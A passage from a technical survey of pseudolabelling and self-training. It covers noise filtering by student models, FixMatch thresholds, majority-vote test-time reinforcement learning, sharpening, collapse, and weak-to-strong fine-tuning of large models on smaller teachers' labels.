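With too few pseudolabels, the student usually discards too much signal. As the number approaches 400, the gain shrinks to zero because the student becomes nearly an exact copy of the labeller. In the last row, however, a student with only two or three pseudolabels still outperforms the labeller. The paper attributes such cases to noise concentrated in a few strong directions.

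They also examined a student with more features than its teacher, in the kind of random-feature model that Medvedev and colleagues used. Too many pseudolabels can make this student worse than its teacher. In one example, the signal lies in 20 of 400 dimensions, the teacher has 16 random features and the student has 320. Their formula predicts that the student outperforms the teacher with about 45 to 143 pseudolabels, does worse with between 143 and 649, and outperforms it again above 649. The student's error peaks near 320 pseudolabels, where it has just enough features to fit every label and its weights become unstable. Above that number, the student's limited number of features filters out teacher errors, and additional pseudolabels only make the weights more stable. If the student has more than 400 features and more than 400 pseudolabels, it copies the teacher exactly.

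Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar dependence on the number of pseudolabels in language models, but their own theorems and experiments concern only linear models.

### Repeating the filter

If one round removes more noise than signal, further rounds might remove more noise. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a loop in which the first model learns from noisy labels and each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions on a new batch of inputs. Every round uses fewer inputs than there are dimensions. In the simplest case, one direction has variance s and contains the whole signal, and the others have variance 1.

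Let ρ be the number of dimensions per input. A round keeps a share s/(s + ρ − 1) of the signal on average, but only a share 1/ρ of the noise, because the noise is spread over all directions. The prediction risk is the sum of two parts. After t rounds of retraining, the part due to lost signal is

(mean square of the signal) × [1 − (s/(s + ρ − 1))^(t+1)]²

The exponent is t + 1 because the first model also loses some signal. The second part comes from noise. Each round divides this part by ρ and adds a small amount because the new inputs are chosen at random.

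For example, let s = 25 and ρ = 2, so that each round keeps 96% of the signal and half of the noise. If the signal has a mean square of 25 and the original labels have a noise variance of 1, the formulas give:

| Rounds of retraining | Risk from lost signal | Risk from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
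| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Unlimited | 25.00 | 0 | 25.00 |

The total follows a U-shaped curve. It is lowest after two rounds, and by the fifth the model is worse than it was at the start. If the loop continues, the model forgets everything and always predicts zero.

When the signal lies in several directions, the weaker ones disappear first. At ρ = 2, a direction with variance 4 keeps 80% of its signal per round, so about half is gone after two rounds of retraining. Retraining may already have erased a rare or subtle feature by the round that is best for the task as a whole.

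Choosing that round normally requires true labels for validation. Wu, Yang and Sun estimate the risk from the original noisy training labels and the later inputs, and prove that the estimate becomes accurate as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow. A developer could use it to decide when to stop without holding out labels. The proof covers linear regression with a new batch of Gaussian inputs in each round, so it does not apply directly to loops that relabel the same data or keep only confident pseudolabels.

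They also ran the loop with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. With a noise level of 0.4 in the initial labels, the test error fell and then rose. At 0.8, it fell for longer, as the theory predicts when there is more noise to remove.

### Can a student learn at a faster rate?

The gains described so far are for a fixed amount of data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, ask whether the student's error can also fall faster than the teacher's as the teacher receives more true labels. In many regression problems, the error falls as a power of the number of labels n, such as n^(−1/2), and it falls faster when the exponent is larger in magnitude.

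Their model combines random features with a ridge penalty. Its behaviour depends mainly on how many directions a learner effectively fits, starting with the strongest. In one case that their theory covers, a learner that fits M directions has a risk of roughly

1/M² + M/n

leaving out constant factors. The first term is the signal in the directions left out, and the second is the noise in those fitted. The best choice is to fit about n^(1/3) directions, which gives a risk proportional to n^(−2/3).

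Suppose n is one million and the teacher's penalty is so small that the teacher fits 10,000 directions. Its risk is about 0.01, nearly all from noise. A student that fits only the strongest 100 directions has a risk of about 0.0002. If the student fits fewer than about ten, it loses so much signal that it does worse than its teacher. A teacher that always fits a number of directions proportional to n never improves as n grows, because M/n stays constant. Its student can still achieve the n^(−2/3) rate if it has enough pseudolabels and features.

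The student can also improve the rate when noise is not the main source of the teacher's error. If the teacher has too few random features, its approximation of the true function contains spurious patterns even when all its training labels are correct. A student with more features can filter out some of these patterns. This requires a sufficiently smooth true function and a suitable penalty for the student. It does not occur if the student has unlimited pseudolabels or if both models have unlimited features.

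If the teacher already has the best penalty and enough features, no student in this model achieves a better exponent, although a student might still reduce the error by a constant factor. Ildiz and colleagues found in 2025 that students in linear regression without a penalty cannot improve the exponent. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that their formula for the student's risk is accurate, but the proof covers only some of the cases they consider. The formula also agreed closely with simulations in 20,000 dimensions and with experiments on MNIST digits.

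## Selecting, perturbing and voting on pseudolabels

In the linear models above, a student removes some of its teacher's errors through its penalty, features or training length. A developer can also discard the pseudolabels most likely to be wrong, make the student's inputs harder than the teacher's, or combine several answers into one label.

### Keeping only the confident labels

Selection takes a set of pseudolabels with confidence scores and returns a smaller set. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined it with altered images in a simple procedure that uses one network as both teacher and student. Each update has five steps:

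1. Draw 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.
2. Alter each unlabelled image weakly, with a random flip and a small shift, and compute the network's class probabilities for it.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, use that class as the pseudolabel. Otherwise, ignore the image in this update.
4. Alter the same unlabelled image strongly, with random distortions and a blanked-out patch.
5. Change the network's weights to reduce the sum of its loss on the labelled images and its loss in predicting the pseudolabels from the strongly altered images.

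The second loss is an average over all 448 images, and ignored images count as zero. Few predictions reach 0.95 early in training, so the pseudolabels' influence starts small and grows as the network becomes more confident. Lee's method needed a schedule of rising weights to get the same effect.

The table gives average error rates on CIFAR-10 over five choices of labelled images.

| True labels | Plain pseudolabelling | FixMatch |
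|---|---|---|
| 40 | – | 11.4% |
| 250 | 49.8% | 5.1% |
| 4,000 | 16.1% | 4.3% |

With only one labelled image per class, accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. Random choices gave accuracies between 49% and 85%. When Sohn and colleagues chose the most typical image of each class, median accuracy was 78%. With the least typical images it was 10%, no better than chance. They identified the typical images using models trained on all the labels, so the experiment tested whether typicality explained the variation but did not provide a practical way to choose images.

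### What a threshold costs

A higher threshold gives more accurate pseudolabels but fewer of them. Sohn and colleagues measured both effects at the end of training, using one set of 250 labelled images.

| Threshold | Unlabelled images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

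Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removed about 6% of the images. Judging by the number of wrong labels that disappeared, roughly three quarters of the discarded labels were correct, although the comparison is inexact because each row is a separate training run. The discarded images are also the hardest for the network, so the student trains on fewer of the images it could learn most from. The table shows that a very low threshold is harmful, but the differences among the higher thresholds are too small to rank them from single runs.

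A threshold works as intended only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 95% of the predictions to which it assigns a probability of 95%. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased, because the first classifier learned from so few labels. If a classifier is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, a fixed threshold admits too many wrong labels, but keeping the most confident 10% would still select the labels most likely to be correct.

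Overconfidence does more damage when it is uneven. Suppose a teacher labels 90% of ordinary inputs correctly but only 40% of an unusual group that makes up a fifth of the data, for an overall accuracy of 80%. It is confident about all of the unusual group but only half of the ordinary inputs, and it labels 95% of that half correctly. Keeping only the confident labels then lowers label accuracy from 80% to 77% and raises the unusual group's share of the training set from a fifth to a third.

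One remedy is to choose the threshold from the data, and Amini and colleagues describe methods that do this for classifiers that combine many votes. These methods estimate an upper bound on the number of errors above each possible threshold, divide that bound by the number of examples kept, and choose the threshold with the lowest ratio. On several tasks with more than two classes, this worked better than a fixed threshold.

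### Learning which labels to trust

If some true labels exist for related tasks, a developer can train a separate model to predict which pseudolabels are correct. Lang and colleagues use a similar method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but they judge the student's answers instead of the teacher's labels. They give the student an additional output that estimates the probability that its own answer is right, and train this output on other question sets with known answers. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

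With the weaker of the two teachers, this raised the student's accuracy from 77.9% to 83.3% on science questions, from 65.9% to 68.6% on yes-or-no reading questions, and from 72.0% to 75.1% on a test of everyday reasoning. With the stronger teacher, students gained about 2.5 points on each task. Removing the selector there eliminated the whole gain on everyday reasoning but less than a third of the gain on science questions, so selection was not the only source of improvement.

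Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the teacher's labels instead. They train a small network on a data set with true labels to estimate the probability that the teacher's answer is right from the teacher's internal activations at the end of that answer. They then use the network to score the teacher's answers to new questions and keep the highest-scoring ones. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples chosen in different ways. The numbers before and after each arrow are the sizes of the teacher and student in billions of parameters.

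| Task and models | Untrained student | Random teacher labels | Most confident labels | Selector's choice | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1 → 13 | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7 → 8 | 18.9% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
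| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1 → 13 | 0% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for learned selection, because labels chosen at random or by confidence barely improved the student. It also shows a weakness of PGR, which is 0.83 even for random labels because the teacher scored 43.1%, far below the untrained student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's score. By that measure, random labels recovered 12% of the possible gain, and labels picked by the learned selector recovered 96%. In mathematics, the selector improved on random labels by less than a point.

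In the fourth row, students of a teacher that solved only 6.9% of the chess puzzles did better than students trained on true solutions. To find out why, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles and replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones. Accuracy hardly changed, at 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the selector chose. The selector favoured easier puzzles, but training on a random sample with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%. A chess program also rated many of the teacher's supposed errors as good moves, often stronger than the official ones.

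The gains also build up over several students. When each student taught the next larger one, the final 14-billion-parameter model solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest teacher taught it directly.

These selectors still depend on supervision. They worked on new data sets with the same format of question and answer but did worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Choosing a threshold in a principled way also takes some true labels from the new task. If a share r of n checked labels above a threshold is wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

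r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 500 checked labels, 4% of them wrong and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.5%. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept this bound under 10%. The labels that passed met the target but made up only 16% of the pool. The bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, so searching over many thresholds requires a further correction.

### Making the student's task harder

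Besides the threshold, FixMatch needs to label a weakly altered version of each image and train the student to predict that label from a strongly altered version. When Sohn and colleagues gave the student weakly altered images too, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, even with the threshold in place. When they instead used strongly altered images for labelling, training failed early.

Perturbation makes a labelled example harder but keeps its label. The student then can't match the labels just by computing exactly what its teacher computed. Perturbation also encourages consistency between neighbours, which, as explained earlier, can correct mistakes. It fails if it changes the example's true label.

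Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) made the method prominent in image recognition shortly before FixMatch, with *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a teacher network on its labelled images, then used it to label 300 million other photographs without perturbing them. They dropped labels with a confidence below 0.3, and balanced the classes by keeping at most 130,000 of the most confident images in each and duplicating images in classes that had fewer. They then trained a larger student on the true labels and pseudolabels together, distorting the images and randomly switching off parts of the network. The student became the next teacher, and they trained a new student from scratch.

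The first teacher was about 85.0% accurate, and the larger network reached 85.5% when trained only on the true labels. Adding pseudolabels raised this to 87.6% after one round, 88.1% after two and 88.4% after three. The third round also used twice as many unlabelled images per update, so the last 0.3 points may not be due to the better teacher. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers, the gain was much larger, from 49.6% to 83.7%.

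Xie and colleagues then removed the noise step by step in a smaller experiment with a single round and a student the same size as its teacher.

| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student with all noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without image distortion | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any noise on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 84.3% |
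| Noise in the teacher too | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Without noise, most of the gain disappeared. The labels were the teacher's probabilities, so a student that copied the teacher exactly would have fitted them as well as possible. With noise, even an exact copy gives inexact answers, so the student has something to learn. Xie and colleagues also suggest that when parts of the student are switched off, the full teacher acts like a committee of smaller networks and the student like a single member that has to imitate it. The last row supports keeping the teacher at full strength while it labels.

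Other models have since passed the ImageNet record. FixMatch used the same contrast between clean labelling and noisy learning within a single training run, so it didn't need to train a new student in every round.

### What a vote does to two answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each word, or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it computes. Voting takes many of these answers and uses the most common one as the pseudolabel.

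Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. Nine independent answers have a correct majority with probability

Σ (9 choose k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), summed from k = 5 to 9, or about 73%

If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority vote about a 27% chance of being right. Adding votes favours whichever answer is already more common, so with 65 votes the two probabilities are about 95% and 5%.

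More votes do not correct a model's preference for a wrong answer, because every vote comes from that same model. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% on 70% of the questions and 40% on the rest. A single answer is then right 54% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 59% of the time. With unlimited votes, accuracy reaches 70%, the share of questions on which the model prefers the right answer.

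Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general formula. Let p be the probability of the right answer and V the probability that the majority of m answers differs from the model's more probable answer. The vote is wrong with probability V if p is above one half and 1 − V if it is below, where

V ≤ e^(−2m(p − 1/2)²)

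Extra votes remove only the error due to V. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which of the two cases applies, because a model that strongly favours a wrong answer looks as reliable as one that strongly favours the right one.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, as with noisy labels in ten classes. Voting therefore works best when mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers, as they often are in arithmetic, and worst when one mistake is especially likely.

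### Training a language model on its own majority

Majority voting takes a lot of computation because the model must answer each question many times. Training on the results can produce a model that does nearly as well with one answer per question. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Jiaxin Huang and colleagues had a model write several worked solutions to each question, used a majority vote to choose among them, and trained the model on the chosen solutions. The accuracy of the original model's vote seems to limit how accurate the trained model can become, because the method has no source of better labels.

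In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the single round with *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded answers more probable. Their model writes 64 answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. After each update, the new model writes new answers for another vote. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their solutions.

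The accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter math model rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. It fell slightly on graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, the model's progress was close to that of one rewarded with the true answers to the same questions.

The trained models also exceeded the supposed ceiling, which was the accuracy of the original model's vote. In one experiment with a smaller model, a single answer after training was over 20 points more accurate than that vote. Repeated voting makes this possible, because what the model learns on one question can change which answer is most common on another. Wang and colleagues followed individual problems in a similar experiment and found that the trained model solved most of the problems the original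 vote had solved, and occasionally solved others.

Zuo and colleagues also explain the gains on hard problems by noting that many rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose that a wrong answer wins with 17% of the votes and the right answer has 5%. Those 22% of answers get the wrong reward, but the other 78% are wrong answers that correctly get none. A high share of correct rewards does not ensure that training moves in the right direction, though, because in this example every rewarded answer is wrong. Direct progress towards correct solutions has to come from questions where the vote is right.

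Part of the improvement may also come from learning to finish and present an answer. Before training, the smaller model solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, barely more than its 22% on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, or word fragments, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71%, while accuracy on the hardest problems rose only to 39%. These results could come from a model that already had the necessary skill but rambled.

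Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that voting suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions but not programming tasks, where two correct programs may look quite different. On mathematics, that paper got its best results by combining voting with training on related problems chosen from an existing collection.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested the method on five models and six sets of questions, and reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak. Accuracy rose above the original model's in 23 of the 30 cases and fell below it in four, and training collapsed in the other three. In the worst completed run, a small model's accuracy on university-level mathematics fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

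The paper's own variant makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It also stores answers that once won a unanimous vote, and trains on them again if the vote later changes. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 cases, and the small model in the example improved to 45.3%. Two runs still collapsed. The variant reduces the harm from close votes, but it does not protect against a large majority for a wrong answer.

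### Improvement as sharpening

Voting adds no information about the true answers, so any improvement it brings needs another explanation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training makes information already in the model easier to use. They call this *sharpening*, which means shifting the model's probability towards the responses that score highest on a measure of its own certainty. Their simplest measure is the probability the model assigns to the entire response.

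A model can fail to produce the response to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose a model starts its response with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it chooses equally among three continuations, and after "B" only one is possible. The most probable complete response starts with "B" and has a probability of 40%, while each response starting with "A" has a probability of 20%. Choosing the most probable word at every step would start with "A" and miss it. Finding the most probable long response can be computationally infeasible, even though calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

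One way to sharpen a model is to sample N responses to each prompt, keep the most probable and train on those. This requires the best response to turn up in the sample. If its probability is 1%, about 300 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. Huang and colleagues summarise the difficulty with the average, over prompts, of

1 / (probability of the most probable response)

This average is 100 if the best response has a probability of 1% on every prompt. It is 505 if the probability is 10% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, so a few hard prompts can account for most of the samples needed. They prove that, in the worst case, the total number of samples must grow in proportion to this average, and that the simple method uses close to the fewest samples possible.

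Reinforcement learning can also sharpen a model if the reward is the log-probability the original model gives a response. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the ideal result raises every response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the total to 1. For two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40%, β = 1 gives 69% and 31%, and β = 0.2 gives 92% and 8%. Voting amplifies probabilities in the same way, except that it adds up the probabilities of all responses with the same final answer.

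Sharpening helps only if a model's more probable responses are also more likely to be correct. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often gave better answers than choosing the most probable word at each step. Training on the chosen responses preserved gains in the cases they tested. Their theorems cover how efficiently a model can find its own most probable responses, not whether those responses are correct.

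### Confirmation bias, drift and collapse

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that a network trained by simple pseudolabelling overfits its own wrong labels, a problem known as confirmation bias. They reduced it by putting a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch and by training on *mixup* images, which are weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. With these changes, pseudolabelling alone outperformed the more complex methods of the time. Amini and colleagues describe another remedy, in which one output layer produces the pseudolabels and a separate one learns from them.

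*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudolabels after training has converged, and finds that the bias is more severe when there are fewer true labels. Starting with better pseudolabels improved the final result, which suggests that much of the harm occurs early, while the classifier is still poor.

A simple calculation shows why the problem cannot be detected from the loop's own statistics. Suppose each new model is right as often as a majority vote over nine of its predecessor's answers.

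| Round | Right answer starts at 60% | Right answer starts at 40% | Share of the more common answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 94% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

The average reward and the level of agreement rise in exactly the same way on both questions. Only a comparison with true answers separates them. The training curves therefore have to include accuracy on a few truly labelled examples if they are to show these failures:

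| Failure | Curves that need no true labels | Accuracy against true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Loss on pseudolabels falls and more of them pass the threshold | Levels off while some wrong labels remain |
| Drift | Agreement and reward keep rising | Rises, then slowly falls |
| Collapse | Predictions may become nearly identical, so agreement can look excellent | Drops towards chance |

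FixMatch collapsed when trained without strong alterations, with a final accuracy of 12%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. A run can also fail without the model becoming overconfident. In two failed runs that Zuo and colleagues attribute to poor settings, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high throughout, so the model never settled on consistent answers.

The choice of reward affects how often training collapses. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a method that rewards the model's confidence directly collapsed in 11 of 30 cases, while voting collapsed in three. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that methods that take their reward from the model itself succeed at first and then collapse. Training on small data sets prevented collapse. The number of steps before collapse predicted how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning, so a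 failed run can serve as a quick test of what the model can already do.

Stopping early or using less data can limit the damage, but neither corrects a wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote in every round. It proposes checking answers with an external tool, which can overturn the majority because its evidence does not come from the model's votes.

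## Large pretrained models trained on a weaker model's labels

A model that trains on its own majority answers has to rely on what it has already learned, and the same may be true of a large language model that learns from a much weaker teacher. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This gives it a *representation*, a set of internal features it can reuse for other tasks. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on one task.

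One hypothesis is that pretraining allows the student to correct its teacher. In the pretrained representation, examples of a class may already form a cluster, and examples with similar meanings may lie close together. The pseudolabels would then mainly select one of the student's existing concepts, much as a few labels are enough to name a cluster. Burns and colleagues started from a similar idea, that the teacher only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows".

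### Teaching GPT-4 with a much smaller model

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest, which was roughly at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels for half of the data, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on those pseudolabels. Fine-tuning the larger model on true labels gave the performance ceiling.

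The experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to questions with two possible answers. In chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In *reward modelling*, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions as rewards when they train chatbots.

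| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest teachers, and above 0.4 for some pairs of similar size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

A student with a PGR near zero may have lost ability during fine-tuning. The models had seen chess games during pretraining, and some large students that matched their much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning.

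### Letting the student overrule its teacher

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks with a *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own answers. The target for each example is

(1 − α) × (teacher's probability) + α × (student's own answer, as 0 or 1)

The student's answer counts as 1 for the half of each batch with the highest predicted probabilities, and as 0 for the rest. This keeps the student from giving every example the same label, but assumes that the two classes are equally common. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

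Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 70% probability of being true, while the student gives it 20%, which falls in the lower half of the batch. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 70%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 70%, or 17.5%, which is close to the student's own prediction. If the teacher had given the statement 99%, the target would still be only about 25%.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. That fits how the method works, because reinforcing a student's own answers helps only if they tend to be right where the student and teacher disagree.

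Later results with open models are less uniform. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues also tried this loss on their 14-billion-parameter student. The table shows PGR without and with the loss.

| Task | GPT-2 as teacher | Qwen-1.8B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.46 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.59 |
| Yes-no reading questions | 0.04 → −0.11 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Everyday reasoning | 0.21 → 0.27 | 0.21 → 0.21 |

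The loss helped in four cases, made no difference in one and did harm in one, which was the task where the student had learned least from its teacher.

On chess, Burns and colleagues got better results with a chain of models. The smallest model's labels were used to train a slightly larger one, whose labels were used to train the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This improved performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, chains gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

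### How much of the teacher the student copies

If a student agrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is right, the student must have copied some of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found high agreement on all three kinds of task, often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy.

However, larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to imitate the teacher and were trained to do so in the same way. Pretrained models may have difficulty reproducing the errors of smaller models from limited data. The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mostly on examples the teacher had labelled wrongly.

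Burns and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on science questions to test how much the kind of label error matters. They trained linear classifiers on fixed features from one language model. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the teacher. They then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, flipping enough at random to match the teacher's accuracy, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly the accuracy those labels had before the flips, so it removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

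This confirms the theory's distinction between random errors and errors that the student can represent. The same contrast appeared in fine-tuning whole language models. When the wrong labels were all on the longest examples, students learned them much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. When the wrong labels were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the teacher's answer, so the student needed no skill to imitate the teacher. Compared with the original questions, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A student that knows the right answer can therefore still copy the teacher's answer when that answer is easy to predict.

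### Does the student already know the task?

If pseudolabels mainly select a concept, a strong student should do well with very little supervision. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks by giving models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Small models did poorly, but for the largest models, prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

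More recent models show the same pattern. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose label-selection method was described earlier, also trained students on randomly chosen labels from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family. This teacher answered 52.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of students from the same family.

| Student's parameters | Before training | Trained on the teacher's labels | Trained on true labels |
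|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| 4 billion | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% |
| 8 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% |

The three larger students were already more accurate than the teacher before they saw any labels. In the first row, the teacher and student are the same model. Training on its own answers improved its score by 6.6 points, compared with 9.3 points for training on true labels. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning here therefore cannot come from new facts. Some of it may come from learning how to answer questions of this form.

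The teacher's quality made little difference in competition mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter student that started at 18.9% reached 26.0% with a teacher that scored 4.3%, 27.2% with one that scored 10.9%, and 26.8% with an untrained copy of itself as the teacher. With true labels, it reached between 27.4% and 28.7%.

Many of these questions, or close variants, may have appeared in the language models' pretraining data. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage* and warn that it may make their results too optimistic. They therefore ran a test in which the students were two image networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns features from unlabelled images. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Training only a final linear layer on AlexNet's labels gave the students accuracies of 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and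 74.9%. The features learned without labels were enough for both students to outperform AlexNet, although the better student still fell more than ten points short of its ceiling.

The part of the hypothesis about existing knowledge has good support, but these results do not show that clusters or neighbours are the reason the student outperforms its teacher. Burns and colleagues tried to use neighbours directly by having the student rephrase its inputs and penalising it for answering the two versions differently, which is close to what the expansion theorems recommend. They found no improvement on the language tasks they tried. The student may already have been consistent, or its paraphrases may not have connected the teacher's errors to correctly labelled examples. Burns and colleagues also did not tune the method fully, so the role of neighbours in these models remains largely untested.

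### Features that the teacher has and the student lacks

A student's representation can differ from its teacher's in two ways, one helpful and one harmful. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the helpful difference, with the example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. The teacher may rely on many details of the car's design, while the student uses the logo. If the teacher learned from a few noisy labels, its errors depend on those design details. Because the student does not use them, the errors act like random noise in its training labels, much as in co-training.

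In their model, the teacher and student both learn linear functions of fixed features. The teacher's features span d_w dimensions, the student's span d_s, and the overlap between them is o dimensions. Both sets of features can represent the true function almost perfectly, so nearly all of the teacher's error comes from noise in its training labels. If the student trains on N pseudolabels, the share of this error that it inherits is

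[o + (d_s/N) × (d_w − o)] / d_w

The student copies the noise in the shared dimensions, however many pseudolabels it has. In the teacher's other dimensions, the noise averages out as N grows. The table applies the formula to sizes from Dong and colleagues' simulations, with 200 dimensions for the teacher and 100 for the student.

| Overlap | Error inherited with 1,000 pseudolabels | With 10,000 pseudolabels |
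|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 90 dimensions | 50.5% | 45.6% |

The simulations matched the predictions and showed two limits. With an overlap of 90, the student outperformed its teacher but not the same kind of model trained directly on the teacher's true labels. When label noise was too low to dominate the error, the student could do worse than its teacher.

Dong and colleagues then predicted people's ages from photographs of their faces. The student was CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and the teachers were five older image networks. All six models kept their pretrained features fixed. Teachers whose features differed more from the student's led to larger relative gains. These results confirm the prediction for linear students with fixed features, provided that noise is the teacher's main problem.

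### Features that the student has and the teacher lacks

The opposite mismatch limits the student. If a task depends on a feature that the teacher does not have, the teacher's labels contain little information about it. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate the cost. Let y be the list of true labels for the student's n training inputs. Let P_w be a matrix that keeps the part of such a list that the teacher can learn from its main features, and let P_s do the same for the student. Then, for large samples,

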